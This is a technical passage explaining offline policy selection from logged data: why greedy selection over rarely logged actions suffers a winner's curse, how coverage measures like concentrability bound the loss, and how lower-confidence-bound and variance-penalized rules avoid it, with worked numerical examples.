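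Underestimating the best action can also matter in a single log. If that action is rarely logged and its logged rewards happen to be low, the greedy rule will choose a more frequently logged action instead. Jin and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the best policy limits what any learning method can achieve. However, a more cautious rule, such as the lower confidence bound rule, can keep errors about bad policies from determining the choice.

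The formula also explains the usual mathematical guarantee for greedy policies. If no policy's estimate is off by more than R, the first and third parts are each at most R, so the suboptimality is at most 2R. But R must bound the error for every policy, including the bad ones. In the running example, the largest overestimate among the alternatives averages about 0.24, which gives a bound of about 0.48. This bound is too loose to be useful because the worst possible choice loses only 0.12.

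### Equal and unequal noise

A high estimate could come from a good action or from good luck. Which is more likely depends on how much the actions truly differ and how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the analyst's prior, before looking at the log, is that the actions' true means follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². Suppose also that the estimate for an action with n records is normally distributed around its true mean, with variance σ²/n.

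Bayes' rule combines these two sources of information in proportion to their precision, which is one over the variance. The expected true mean, given the estimate, is

E[μ | μ̂] = m + w(μ̂ − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls each estimate toward the prior mean m. Statisticians call this shrinkage. An estimate based on many records has a weight near 1 and barely moves, while one based on a few noisy records has a small weight and moves most of the way to m.

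If all the actions have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, they have the same w, so shrinkage brings the estimates closer together without changing their order. The action with the highest estimate then also has the highest expected true mean, and no rule using the same information can do better on average than choosing it. The greedy rule will still make mistakes, as in the three-option table above, and the winning estimate will still be too high.

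If the noise is unequal, the order can change. Action A has a higher expected true mean than action B only if

w_A(μ̂_A − m) > w_B(μ̂_B − m)

If an action has a small weight, its estimate must therefore be much further above the prior mean to justify choosing it. The greedy rule compares μ̂_A with μ̂_B directly, as if both weights were equal.

With a prior mean of 0.45 and a prior standard deviation of 0.05, most actions in the running example have success rates between 0.35 and 0.55. For an alternative with 10 records, σ²/n is 0.24/10 = 0.024, so its weight is w = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.024) ≈ 0.094. The usual action has a weight of about 0.99.

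| Action | Record | Raw estimate | Weight | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action | 5,148 of 9,900 | 0.52 | 0.990 | 0.519 |
| Alternative | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.094 | 0.474 |
| Alternative | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.094 | 0.502 |

After shrinkage, the estimate for the alternative with 7 successes falls well below the estimate for the usual action. Even 10 successes out of 10 would not raise it above that. The prior has as much influence as σ²/τ² = 0.24/0.0025 = 96 records, so ten new records can't move the estimate far. An alternative would need a 70% success rate over nearly 40 records before its shrunken estimate overtook that of the usual action.

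These calculations use a variance of 0.24 for the alternatives' rewards. If an analyst instead used the variance of the logged rewards, the perfect record of ten identical rewards would have a sample variance of zero, so w would equal 1 and the formula would not shrink the estimate.

The conclusion also depends on the prior's standard deviation. If it were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the estimate for the alternative with 7 successes would shrink only to about 0.61 and would still rank first. The ranking changes at about 0.10. So 7 successes out of 10 is weak evidence for switching if actions rarely differ by much, but a reasonable basis for it if they often differ by 20 percentage points or more. In the example, the eleven true means have a standard deviation of only about 0.035.

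If the prior is right, each shrunken estimate is the expected true mean given the data, so choosing the highest one does not cause a winner's curse on average. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates for this reason, but Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may not know where to get the probability distributions this requires. The analyst can partly solve this problem by estimating the prior from the log, based on how much the actions' averages differ beyond what noise would produce, though this works better with many actions than with a few.

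Ben-Haim's own proposal needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors without its true value falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 0.45, the usual action's estimate could be about 14 standard errors too high, compared with only 1.6 for an alternative estimated at 0.70, so the rule chooses the usual action. With a minimum of 0.55, the usual action's estimate already falls short, and the rule picks the alternative. The result can therefore depend heavily on the minimum.

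### Two published examples of greedy failure

In both of the following examples, the best action makes up most of the log, and the greedy rule still fails.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, a good one with a true mean reward of 1 and a bad one with a true mean reward of 0. Each reward includes normal noise with variance 1. In a log of N records, the good action appears N − 1 times and the bad action once. Chen and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's expected suboptimality is at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2.

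The proof counts only the logs in which the good action's average falls below 1 and the bad action's single reward is at least 1. These events are independent and have probabilities of 0.5 and at least 0.15, so both occur with probability at least 0.075. The proof leaves out the logs in which the good action's average is slightly above 1 and the bad action's reward is higher still.

An exact calculation includes them. The bad action's estimate minus the good action's estimate is normal with mean −1 and variance 1 + 1/(N − 1) = N/(N − 1). The greedy rule chooses wrongly when this difference is positive, which has probability

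P(wrong choice) = Φ(−√((N − 1)/N))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A wrong choice has a suboptimality of exactly 1, so the probability of making one is also the expected suboptimality. It is 0.24 for a log of two records and 0.17 for ten, and it approaches 0.16 as the log grows. The remaining error comes from the single record of the bad action.

In this example, the log contains only one record of the bad action, however long the log is. If the logging policy took the bad action with a fixed positive probability, the log would eventually contain many records of it, and the greedy rule would then avoid it. The example therefore applies to logs that grow without gaining records of the alternatives, as can happen when an adaptive system stops exploring.

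The other example, from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), has a huge number of actions. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If a bad action appears only once in the data, there is a 25% chance that its estimated reward is 1, which is higher than the best action's 0.5. With ten such actions, the chance that at least one has an estimate of 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

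More generally, one can prove that for any ε below 0.3 and any log of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action has a propensity of at least 1/1.1 (about 0.91), yet the greedy rule's expected suboptimality is at least ε.

The proof constructs a problem with N³ actions for a log of N records. The logging policy chooses the best action with probability 1/1.1, and that action always gives a reward of 2ε. The other actions share the remaining probability equally, and each gives a reward of either 2.1ε or 0 with equal chance. Their true mean is 1.05ε, so choosing one of them instead of the best action lowers the expected reward by 0.95ε.

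With N = 500 and ε = 0.3, there are 125 million actions. The best one always pays 0.60, and the others pay 0.63 or nothing. About 455 of the 500 records are of the best action, and the other 45 or so are spread across the alternatives. With a probability of at least 0.998, no alternative appears more than once, because there are so many of them. About half of the alternatives in the log therefore have an average of 0.63, and the greedy rule picks one of them.

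The greedy rule could avoid this only if every logged alternative had a reward of zero. With 45 alternatives, the probability of that is 0.5⁴⁵, which is practically zero, so the expected suboptimality is close to 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. Rashidinejad and colleagues allow for the small chance of an unusual log and get a lower bound of 0.9ε, or 0.27 here. Their proof also works for somewhat larger values of ε, so rescaling gives the bound of ε in their result.

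This construction pairs each longer log with a new problem that has even more actions, so the result does not show that the greedy rule would keep failing on one fixed problem as data accumulate. But many real systems have far more state-action pairs than they could log in any reasonable time. In the KuaiRand video data, for example, most user-video pairs have no random record.

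## How much coverage does greedy selection need?

In the running example, the greedy rule usually fails because the log has only 10 records of each alternative, even though it has 9,900 of the best action. A log can therefore cover the best action well and still be unsafe for greedy selection. Only some standard measures of coverage detect this problem.

### From overlap to concentrability

For two treatments, *A Framework for Covariate Balance using Bregman Distances* (2019) defines positivity, or overlap, as 0 < Pr(treatment | characteristics) < 1. With more than two actions, the condition becomes π₀(a|s) > 0 for every state and action, which Douglas and colleagues call strong overlap. Their weak overlap, the support condition for IPW, requires this only for the actions that one particular policy would take.

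The running example satisfies even strong overlap, because a propensity of 0.001 is positive. *ProximalFM* (2026) uses simulated data in which every propensity lies between 0.001 and 0.999. Positivity always holds there, but according to the paper, propensities near those limits leave little randomness for an estimator to use. For this reason, *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) groups violations and near violations as a "lack of adequate positivity".

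A stricter condition requires every propensity π₀(a|s) to be at least some fixed η > 0. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the two-treatment version strict overlap and notes that many statistical analyses need it. The textbook adds that recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that the analyst has dealt with confounding, but also makes the treatment more predictable, which pushes propensities toward 0 or 1. However, if the propensity depends on only a few of the recorded variables, a lower bound that holds for those few also holds for the full set, as *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains.

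Reinforcement learning researchers usually measure coverage by concentrability, which compares how often a policy would visit a state-action pair with how often the log contains it. When each decision stands alone, states occur equally often in the log and in use, so their frequencies cancel:

p(s) π(a|s) / (p(s) π₀(a|s)) = π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)

Rashidinejad and colleagues define two versions. Single-policy concentrability, C*, is the largest value of this ratio for the best policy. All-policy concentrability, written C_all here, is the largest value over every policy. Since a policy can take an action with probability 1, the two become

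C* = maxₛ 1/π₀(π*(s)|s) and C_all = maxₛ,ₐ 1/π₀(a|s)

where π*(s) is the best action in state s. The table gives these measures for three logging policies over the eleven actions in the running example.

| Logging policy | Overlap | Smallest propensity | C* | C_all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the usual action | No | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| Running example | Yes | 0.001 | 1.01 | 1,000 |
| Uniform | Yes | 0.091 | 11 | 11 |

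A floor of η is the same condition as C_all ≤ 1/η. It implies overlap, and it implies C* ≤ 1/η because the best policy is one of the policies that C_all covers. Neither converse holds. A log that contains only the best action has a perfect C* but no overlap. If there are finitely many states and actions, overlap guarantees some floor, but that floor may be far too low to be useful.

Uniform logging lowers C_all to its minimum, the number of actions, because eleven propensities that add up to 1 can't all exceed 1/11. But it makes C* worse by taking records away from the best action.

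Neither ratio depends on the number of states. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks coverage conditions from strong to weak, and the strongest sets a minimum frequency for each state-action pair. With 1,000 equally common states and the running example's propensities in each, C_all is still 1,000, but a rare pair makes up one record in a million. A log of 10,000 records would contain each such pair 0.01 times on average. An analyst therefore has to consider the number of states and the size of the log as well as concentrability.

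### A guarantee for the greedy rule

Suppose an analyst has a confidence interval μ̂(a) ± b(a) for each action in a state, and every interval contains the true mean. Let a* be the best action and â the greedy choice. Then

μ(a*) ≤ μ̂(a*) + b(a*) ≤ μ̂(â) + b(a*) ≤ μ(â) + b(â) + b(a*)

The first and last steps use the intervals, and the middle step holds because the greedy choice has the highest estimate. Rearranging gives

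μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ b(a*) + b(â)

The suboptimality is therefore at most the half-width for the best action plus the half-width for the chosen action. The analyst doesn't know in advance which action the rule will choose, so a guarantee that holds for every log has to allow for the widest interval.

Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any rewards between 0 and 1, gives suitable intervals. With k actions, all of them contain the true means with probability at least 1 − δ if

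b(a) = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n(a)))

For eleven actions and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.018 for the usual action and 0.55 for an alternative. Greedy selection is then guaranteed to choose an action at most 0.57 worse than the best, although even the worst action is only 0.12 worse. Ten times as many records of the usual action would cut its half-width to 0.006 but leave the alternative's at 0.55.

If each count equals its expected value, N π₀(a), the one-state guarantee becomes

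suboptimality ≤ (√C* + √C_all) × √(ln(2k/δ) / (2N))

In the running example, √C* is 1.0 and √C_all is 31.6, so nearly all of the bound comes from the rare actions. Selecting actions by a lower confidence bound removes the C_all term (see the next section).

Published guarantees for greedy selection depend similarly on the rarest action. Jin and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Kitagawa and Tetenov in which the suboptimality shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ηN), where η is the smallest propensity. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, prove a bound for greedy selection with IPW estimates that grows in proportion to C_all. In the running example the bound is about 396, although the loss can't exceed 1. The proof uses only the range of the weighted rewards, which is proportional to C_all. Jiang and Xie explain that a sharper inequality can also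 use the weights' variance, so that the error grows only with the square root of the largest weight.

The greedy rule can perform well even when the upper bound is loose. If each alternative succeeded only 5% of the time, C_all would still be 1,000, but the chance of any alternative getting 6 successes in 10 trials would be about 3 in 100,000, so the rule would almost always choose the best action. The coverage that greedy selection needs therefore depends on how far apart the actions' success rates are, which concentrability doesn't measure.

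The greedy rule can fail even when the log covers the best action well. In the failure case from Rashidinejad and colleagues in the previous section, C* is at most 1.1 however long the log is, so no useful guarantee for the greedy rule can depend on C* and N alone. In the same case, C_all is about 1.4 billion for a log of 500 records.

### When a larger log helps

If the propensities are fixed and positive, the number of records for each alternative grows in proportion to the log, and the greedy rule eventually chooses correctly. But many systems explore less as they gather data, which slows this growth or stops it. The table shows the number of records per alternative in the running example, with the greedy rule's chance of a wrong choice in brackets.

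| Records in the log | Propensity stays at 0.001 | Propensity falls as 1/√N | Propensity falls as 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 (84%) | 10 (84%) | 10 (84%) |
| 100,000 | 100 (8%) | 32 (62%) | 10 (84%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (practically 0%) | 100 (8%) | 10 (84%) |

In the last column, a log 100 times larger makes no difference, because all the new records are of the usual action.

The table uses one propensity for the whole log, chosen according to the log's final size. An adaptive system lowers the propensities of alternatives as it collects data. If an alternative's propensity at decision t is about 1/t, extending the log from 10,000 to 1,000,000 records adds only ln(100) ≈ 4.6 expected records of that alternative. Jin and colleagues note that such systems often reduce exploration faster than existing guarantees for greedy selection allow.

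Adding states and actions has the same effect. If a streaming service treats each user as a separate state and doubles its log by doubling its users, the average number of log entries per user-item pair doesn't change. If its catalog grows as well, that average falls, and the greedy rule chooses from a larger number of noisy estimates. A model that shares information across users or items can help, but only if its assumptions about their similarity are roughly right.

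In the two published failure cases in the previous section, the counts also don't grow, because the problem or the counts are chosen after the log size is fixed. The greedy rule would eventually succeed on the problem that Rashidinejad and colleagues built for 500 records, but it would need about 50 records of each alternative on average, which would take a log of tens of billions of records.

### How many records would be enough

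For the running example, we can calculate how many records of each alternative would keep the greedy rule's chance of error below 5%. The usual action has so many records that we can treat its mean as known to be 0.52. An alternative then causes a mistake only if its estimate is at least 0.12 too high. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this with n records is at most exp(−2n × 0.12²). With ten alternatives, the total is at most 10 times as large, so it is enough that

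10 × exp(−0.0288n) ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≥ ln(200)/0.0288, so each alternative needs at least 184 records. An analyst could get them by extending the log to 184,000 records, about 18 times its current size. Or the log could stay at 10,000 records if the logging policy chose alternatives in 18.4% of decisions instead of 1%. C_all would then fall from 1,000 to about 54.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every reward distribution on the same range. With 184 records, the true chance of error is about 0.5%. A direct binomial calculation gives about 110 records per alternative for a 5% chance of error, but it uses the alternatives' true success rate of 0.40, which an analyst wouldn't know.

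The number of records needed rises steeply as the actions' success rates get closer. If the alternatives succeeded 50% of the time, the gap would be 0.02 instead of 0.12, and the same calculation would give about 6,600 records for each action. Choosing the wrong action would also do less harm, so an analyst might accept a higher chance of doing so.

The number of alternatives only slightly affects how many records each one needs, but it greatly affects the total. With 100 alternatives at the original success rate, each would need 264 records, for a total of 26,400, which is more than the whole log in the example. With only one alternative, 104 records would be enough. The logging policy already chooses alternatives about 100 times, so using all of those choices on the most promising one would almost meet the target without extra exploration. However, the analyst would have to choose that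 alternative before seeing the log, because picking it for its high estimate would bring back the winner's curse.

### What exploration costs

In the running example, collecting 184 records of each of the ten alternatives takes 1,840 decisions, each of which lowers the expected reward by 0.12. Together, these decisions lose about 221 successes, whether the system spreads them over 10,000 records or 184,000. By comparison, deploying the greedy policy learned from the original log loses about 1,000 successes per 10,000 decisions.

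Since the usual action is the best one, exploration could only confirm what the system already does. Exploration is useful if one of the alternatives might be better. Suppose one of them has a true success rate of 0.60, which would add 0.08 successes per decision. Exploring slowly would then also delay the improvement. Waiting for 184,000 records instead of 10,000 would delay it by 174,000 decisions and lose about 13,900 successes.

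Whether to explore depends on how likely a better alternative is and how many decisions the new policy will make. For 10,000 decisions, exploration is worthwhile on average only if that likelihood is above about 27%. For a million decisions, about 1% is enough. These figures account for the small remaining risk of switching to a bad action. However, they treat every success as equally valuable, and a hospital could not justify giving patients a treatment it believed to be worse just because later patients might benefit.

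Zhu and Kveton look for the logging policy with the smallest C_all that still earns at least a fraction α of the existing policy's expected reward. They show that ε-greedy exploration, which mixes the existing policy with uniformly random choices, isn't always the best way to explore under this constraint. If rewards are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the new policy must give each action at least α times its existing probability. If it gave an action less than that, it would earn too little if only that action had a nonzero reward.

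The paper's solution, called water-filling, first multiplies every existing probability by α. It then adds the freed probability to whichever actions have the lowest probability, raising them together until all of it is used. In the paper's example, the existing policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.8.

| Logging policy | First action | Second action | Third action | C_all |
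|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Best uniform mixture | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 | 4.9 |
| Water-filling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3.8 |

Uniform mixing wastes some exploration on the second action, which already has enough. However, it is suboptimal only when the existing policy has more than two distinct probabilities. The running example has just two, so water-filling would give no advantage there.

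The reward constraint can also be much stricter than necessary. Using alternatives for 18.4% of decisions would require α to be no higher than about 0.82, because the constraint must hold even if the alternatives earn nothing. The policy would actually keep 96% of the original reward. Zhu and Kveton therefore extend the method to cases where the designer knows upper and lower limits on each action's reward. Suppose α is 0.95, and the designer knows that the usual action succeeds 52% of the time and each alternative at least 30% of the time. The share of decisions available for alternatives then rises from about 6% to nearly 13%, which would give each alternative about 128 records instead of 60.

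A log designed to evaluate one policy may be a poor basis for greedy selection among all actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated 10,000 actions and a policy that chose evenly among the best ten. For evaluating that policy, 1,000 records of the ten actions with the highest predicted rewards were as useful as 100,000 records of uniformly chosen actions. But the smaller log would contain no records of the other 9,990 actions. If the policy being evaluated always takes the same action in a given state, running that policy gives the lowest evaluation error but leaves no records of the alternatives.

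### Greedy and pessimistic selection on the same log

Once the log is complete, the analyst can change the selection rule but not the coverage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare greedy and pessimistic selection as part of a study of how to learn reward models. Their analysis starts from the average error of the predicted rewards, after subtracting from both the predictions and the true means their average over the logging policy's actions in each state. This leaves the differences between actions unchanged. If the mean squared error of these centered predictions, weighted by how often the logging policy takes each action, is at most γ², then

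greedy suboptimality ≤ 2γ√(C_all − 1)

pessimistic suboptimality ≤ 2γ√(C* − 1)

The pessimistic policy here maximizes estimated value minus a penalty of γ√(C(π) − 1), where C(π) measures how well the log covers policy π.

The proof shows why a low average error isn't enough for the greedy rule. The average weights each action's error by its propensity p, so that error can be as large as γ√(1/p − 1) without pushing the average above γ². For the table of averages in the running example, γ is typically about 0.0155. An alternative's error could then be as large as 0.49, and the usual action's as large as 0.0016.

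With this value of γ, the bound is about 0.98 for greedy selection and 0.003 for pessimistic selection. Any wrong choice is 0.12 worse than the best one, so the pessimistic bound means that the policy must choose the usual action. The greedy bound is too loose to rule out any choice, though it would be about half as large if the proof bounded the error on the best action separately instead of counting the worst error twice.

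Lee and colleagues define their coefficients as averages over states, which can be much smaller than maximums. If 999 of 1,000 equally common states have uniform logging over eleven actions and the last one has the running example's propensities, the average version of C_all is about 12, while the maximum version is 1,000. The average better reflects the possible harm, because a bad choice in one rare state has little effect on a policy's overall value. Their greedy coefficient also leaves out any action that the analyst's model could never rank first. The running example uses a table of averages, which can rank any action first, so no action is left out there.

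Neither coefficient depends on the number of rare actions. C_all is 1,000 whether one alternative or ten have a propensity of 0.001, but the greedy rule is far more likely to choose the wrong action when there are ten.

Pessimism has a better guarantee than greedy selection, but to calculate its penalty, the analyst needs the propensities and an upper limit on the prediction error, neither of which greedy selection uses. Lee and colleagues warn that this limit may be hard to find when the model can't represent the true rewards exactly, because a worst-case value may be too crude to be useful.

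## What does choosing by a lower confidence bound change?

The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule ranks actions by a cautious estimate of their value, which is the action's average reward minus a penalty that is large when the action has few records. The simplest version uses only the counts, average rewards and range of possible rewards, so an analyst can apply it without knowing the propensities.

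### The rule

Rashidinejad and colleagues give the following version for one state, k actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The analyst first picks a failure probability δ, the largest acceptable chance that at least one confidence interval misses its true mean.

1. For each action, count its records, n(a), and average their rewards to get μ̂(a).
2. If n(a) is positive, set the penalty to b(a) = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n(a))).
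3. If n(a) is zero, set the estimate to 0 and the penalty to 1.
4. Choose the action with the highest score, μ̂(a) − b(a).

The penalty is the half-width of the Hoeffding interval from the previous section. The table applies the rule to the running example with δ = 0.01.

| Action | Count | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action | 9,900 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Alternative with 7 successes | 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
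| Alternative with 10 successes | 10 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Even if the rarely logged action succeeded all 10 times, the LCB rule would choose it only if the usual action's average fell below 0.40, which is 24 standard errors under its true mean. The LCB rule therefore always takes the usual action and loses nothing, while the greedy rule loses 0.10 on average.

Step 3 scores an action with no records at −1, so it can't be chosen for that reason alone, as it can under the greedy rule. Even if success counts as 0 and failure as −1, the usual action scores higher, at about −0.50.

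### Why errors on the other actions drop out

Suppose every interval contains its true mean. Let a* be the best action and â the action that the LCB rule chooses. Then

μ(a*) ≤ μ̂(a*) + b(a*)
= [μ̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)
≤ [μ̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)
≤ μ(â) + 2b(a*)

The first line uses the upper end of the best action's interval. The third holds because â has the highest score, and the last uses the lower end of the interval for â. Rearranging gives

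μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ 2b(a*)

The LCB bound omits the half-width for the chosen action, which the greedy bound includes. The LCB rule subtracts each action's half-width from its estimate, and this is the most the estimate can be too high if the true value lies within the interval, so overestimates within the intervals do no harm. In the running example, the LCB bound is 0.04, while the greedy bound with the same δ is 0.64. Any wrong choice would lose 0.12, so if the loss is at most 0.04, the rule has chosen correctly.

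The same steps work if we replace a* with any other action c, which gives μ(c) − μ(â) ≤ 2b(c). Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee can therefore be useful even when the best action has a wide interval. The chosen action will still be nearly as good as any action with many records.

Chen and colleagues apply the lower-bound rule to their example of a good action with N − 1 records and a bad action with one. The greedy rule's chance of error in this example is at least about 0.16, however large N is. The rewards have normal noise, so the penalty becomes √(2 ln(4k/δ)/n(a)). With 1,000 records in total and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.12 for the good action and 3.66 for the bad one. The lower-bound rule would choose the bad action only if that action's one reward were above about 4.5. Its true mean reward is 0, so the chance of that is about 3 in a million.

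### How the loss depends on coverage

The best action appears about N/C* times in a log of N records. Allowing for bad luck, Rashidinejad and colleagues use half that number in the penalty and show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

suboptimality ≤ 2√(C* ln(2k/δ) / N)

provided that N is at least 8C* ln(1/δ). The bound does not contain C_all, and the number of actions matters only through a logarithm. Even the earlier failure case with 125 million actions and 500 records poses no difficulty. With δ = 0.01, the best action has an average of 0.60 and a penalty of about 0.16, so it scores 0.44. An alternative whose only record has a reward of 0.63 has a penalty of 3.46 and scores −2.83.

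Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that if C* is at least 2, then for every selection rule there is a problem on which its expected suboptimality is at least a constant times √(C*/N), or a constant if that is smaller. So no rule can improve on the LCB rule's worst-case performance by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The analyst does not need to know C* for the LCB rule to achieve this.

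### Copying the most frequent action

When C* is below 2, the best action has a propensity above one half, and a much simpler method has a better guarantee. The analyst ignores the rewards and copies whichever action appears most often. This fails only if the best action happens to make up half of the log or less. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the expected suboptimality by

exp(−N × [ln(C*/2) + ½ ln(1/(C* − 1))])

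For C* = 1.5, the term in square brackets is about 0.059. The bound is 0.003 for 100 records and practically zero for 500, whereas the LCB guarantee shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

Copying the most common action in the log works if the people who built the system already chose well. Suppose the usual action makes up 60% of the log and a better one makes up 40%. Copying would never lead to the better action, however long the log became, but the LCB rule would choose it once there were enough records. An analyst can't check whether C* is below 2 without knowing which action is best.

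The penalty √(L/n(a)) gives the greedy rule when L = 0 and copying when L is very large. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of L gives the best rate both at C* = 1.5 and at C* = 6, so tuning L can't fully combine the advantages of the two methods. A log with two actions and success rates near one half shows why.

Suppose first that the best action makes up two-thirds of the log, so C* is 1.5. Its penalty is smaller than the other action's by about 0.51√(L/N). The standard error of the difference between the two averages also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so for a fixed L, this advantage equals the same number of standard errors however long the log is. If the actions are almost equally good, the chance of choosing the worse one therefore does not fall as records accumulate. For that chance to fall exponentially, L has to grow with N.

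Now suppose the best action makes up only one-sixth of the log, so C* is 6. The worse action now gets the head start, which is about 1.35√(L/N). The rule typically chooses the worse action unless the best one is better by more than this amount, and increasing L makes the problem worse. The table shows both effects in a log of 10,000 records. L = 3 corresponds to δ = 0.01.

| | L = 3 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
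| Best action is two-thirds of the log: chance of choosing the worse action if they are almost equal | 20% | Below one in a million |
| Best action is one-sixth of the log: largest advantage the rule typically overlooks | 0.023 | 0.135 |

The errors in the first row cause little loss because the two actions are almost equally good. With copying, this small loss disappears faster.

### Many states

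With at least two states, the LCB rule achieves the best worst-case rate at every value of C*. Rashidinejad and colleagues let states occur in different proportions in the log and in use, so C* is now the largest value of p(s) divided by the fraction of the log that consists of state s with its best action. For S states, they bound the expected suboptimality, up to constants and logarithms, by

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N

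They also prove a matching lower bound for every C* ≥ 1.

The S/N term comes from states where the log has no record of the best action. If a state accounts for one in N decisions and the logging policy always takes the best action there, a log of N records still has about a 37% chance of missing that state entirely, and there may be many such states. When the problem has only one state, the chance of never seeing the best action falls exponentially with N, so copying can have an exponentially small loss.

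The other term contains C* − 1 because the log contains few bad actions when C* is close to 1. The best actions make up at least 1/C* of the log, so all the others together make up at most (C* − 1)/C*, or 1% when C* is 1.01. In states where the best action is at least ten times as common as all the others combined, its penalty is so much smaller than theirs that the rule almost always chooses it. Noise matters mainly in the remaining states, which account for a share of decisions roughly proportional to C* − 1. With 1,000 states, 10 million records and C* = 1.01, this term is about 0.001, compared with about 0.01 if it contained C* instead of C* − 1.

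Copying the most frequent action in each state can fail even when C* is close to 1. For any C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem where the loss from copying stays at C* − 1 or more as the log grows. One such problem has two states and a C* of about 1.2. The first state accounts for 20% of decisions but a third of the log, and the logging policy there takes a bad action slightly more often than the best one. In the second state, it always takes the best action. With enough data, copying chooses the bad action in the first state, which loses 0.2 if that action earns 0 and the best one earns 1. The LCB rule chooses correctly because the log contains many records of both actions.

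This failure happens only if the first state is more common in the log than in use. If states are equally common in both, a C* below 2 means that the best action is logged more than half the time in every state. Copying then works in any state with enough records.

### Applying the rule to whole policies

Counts are of little use when most states appear only once. Jin and colleagues instead apply pessimism to whole policies. From a set of candidate policies, their method chooses the one with the highest

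V̂(π) − R(π)

where V̂(π) is an IPW or doubly robust estimate and R(π) is a bound on its error. The proof for single actions carries over, so the suboptimality is at most 2R(π*) if the bound holds for every candidate. The difficulty is to find such a bound without uniform overlap, that is, without a minimum propensity that applies to every action.

Jin and colleagues set R(π) = β D(π), where β is a constant and D(π) approximates the standard error of the policy's estimate. D(π) is the largest of three quantities, and these two usually matter most:

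(1/N) √(Σᵢ 1{aᵢ = π(sᵢ)} / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ)²)

(1/N) √(Σᵢ 1 / π₀(π(sᵢ)|sᵢ))

The first adds up squared weights over the records where the logged action matches the policy's. The second uses the propensity of the policy's action in every record, even where the logging policy took a different action. A policy that relies on rare actions therefore gets a large penalty even if the log happens to contain none of those actions. In the running example, D is 0.010 for the usual action and 0.32 for each alternative.

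The usual tool for this kind of bound is the empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits the error of an average by using its observed variance. But it requires a limit on the size of each term, and IPW weights have no limit if propensities can be arbitrarily small. Jin and colleagues prove a generalized version that bounds the error divided by D(π). A record with a huge weight increases both the error and D(π), which keeps the ratio under control. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most β D(π) for every candidate policy at once, provided that

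β ≥ 10√(2[d ln(Nk²) + ln(16/δ)])

Here d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate policies is. It is the largest number of states for which we can pick two actions per state so that every way of choosing one of the two in each state matches some candidate policy. When d is larger, noise has more ways to produce a high estimate, so the penalty must be larger.

If the best policy's actions always have propensities of at least 1/C*, the suboptimality is at most proportional to √(dC*/N), up to logarithms. The guarantee for greedy selection replaces C* with C_all. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an expected suboptimality below 0.12√(dC*/N), so no selection rule can overcome poor coverage of the best policy. They state this lower bound for any C*, but it can't hold when C* is below 2. In that case the best action is the only one with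 a propensity above one half, so an analyst who knows the propensities can identify it without reward data.

The method also works on logs from adaptive systems. Suppose the best action keeps a constant propensity while the rarest action's propensity falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of decisions so far. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the pessimistic bound shrinks as 1/√N and the greedy bound as 1/N^¼, where N is the number of records. With 10,000 records, these are 0.01 and 0.1. If the rarest propensity falls as 1/t, the existing greedy bounds no longer apply, but the pessimistic bound is unchanged.

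In simulations with ten actions, Jin and colleagues compared greedy and pessimistic selection on logs where the best action was common and the others became rarer over time. The pessimistic policies did better throughout. The greedy rule did worse when the other actions' propensities fell at a moderate rate than when they fell quickly, because with a quick fall the bad actions had hardly any records that could mislead it. But it failed again on long logs where those propensities were fixed at 0.001. When the best actions were the rare ones, both methods did poorly.

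In simulations of adaptive logging on 33 real classification datasets, choosing by a lower confidence bound gave better policies than greedy learning on many of them, especially when the minimum propensity fell quickly. When it fell slowly, the two methods performed about equally well.

Unlike the count-based LCB rule, this method requires known propensities, so it can't be used on most medical records. Jin and colleagues expect that extending it to logs with estimated propensities will be hard, because actions with tiny propensities rarely appear and it is unclear how to bound the resulting error.

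### An earlier variance penalty

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, had already proposed penalizing policies with uncertain estimates. In terms of rewards, their method chooses the policy with the highest

V̂_M(π) − λ√(Var(π)/N)

V̂_M is an IPW estimate that caps every weight at M. Var(π) is the observed variance of the weighted rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, with λ = 2 and M too large to cap any weight, an alternative with 10 successes out of 10 scores 1 − 2 × 0.316 = 0.37, while the usual action scores 0.51.

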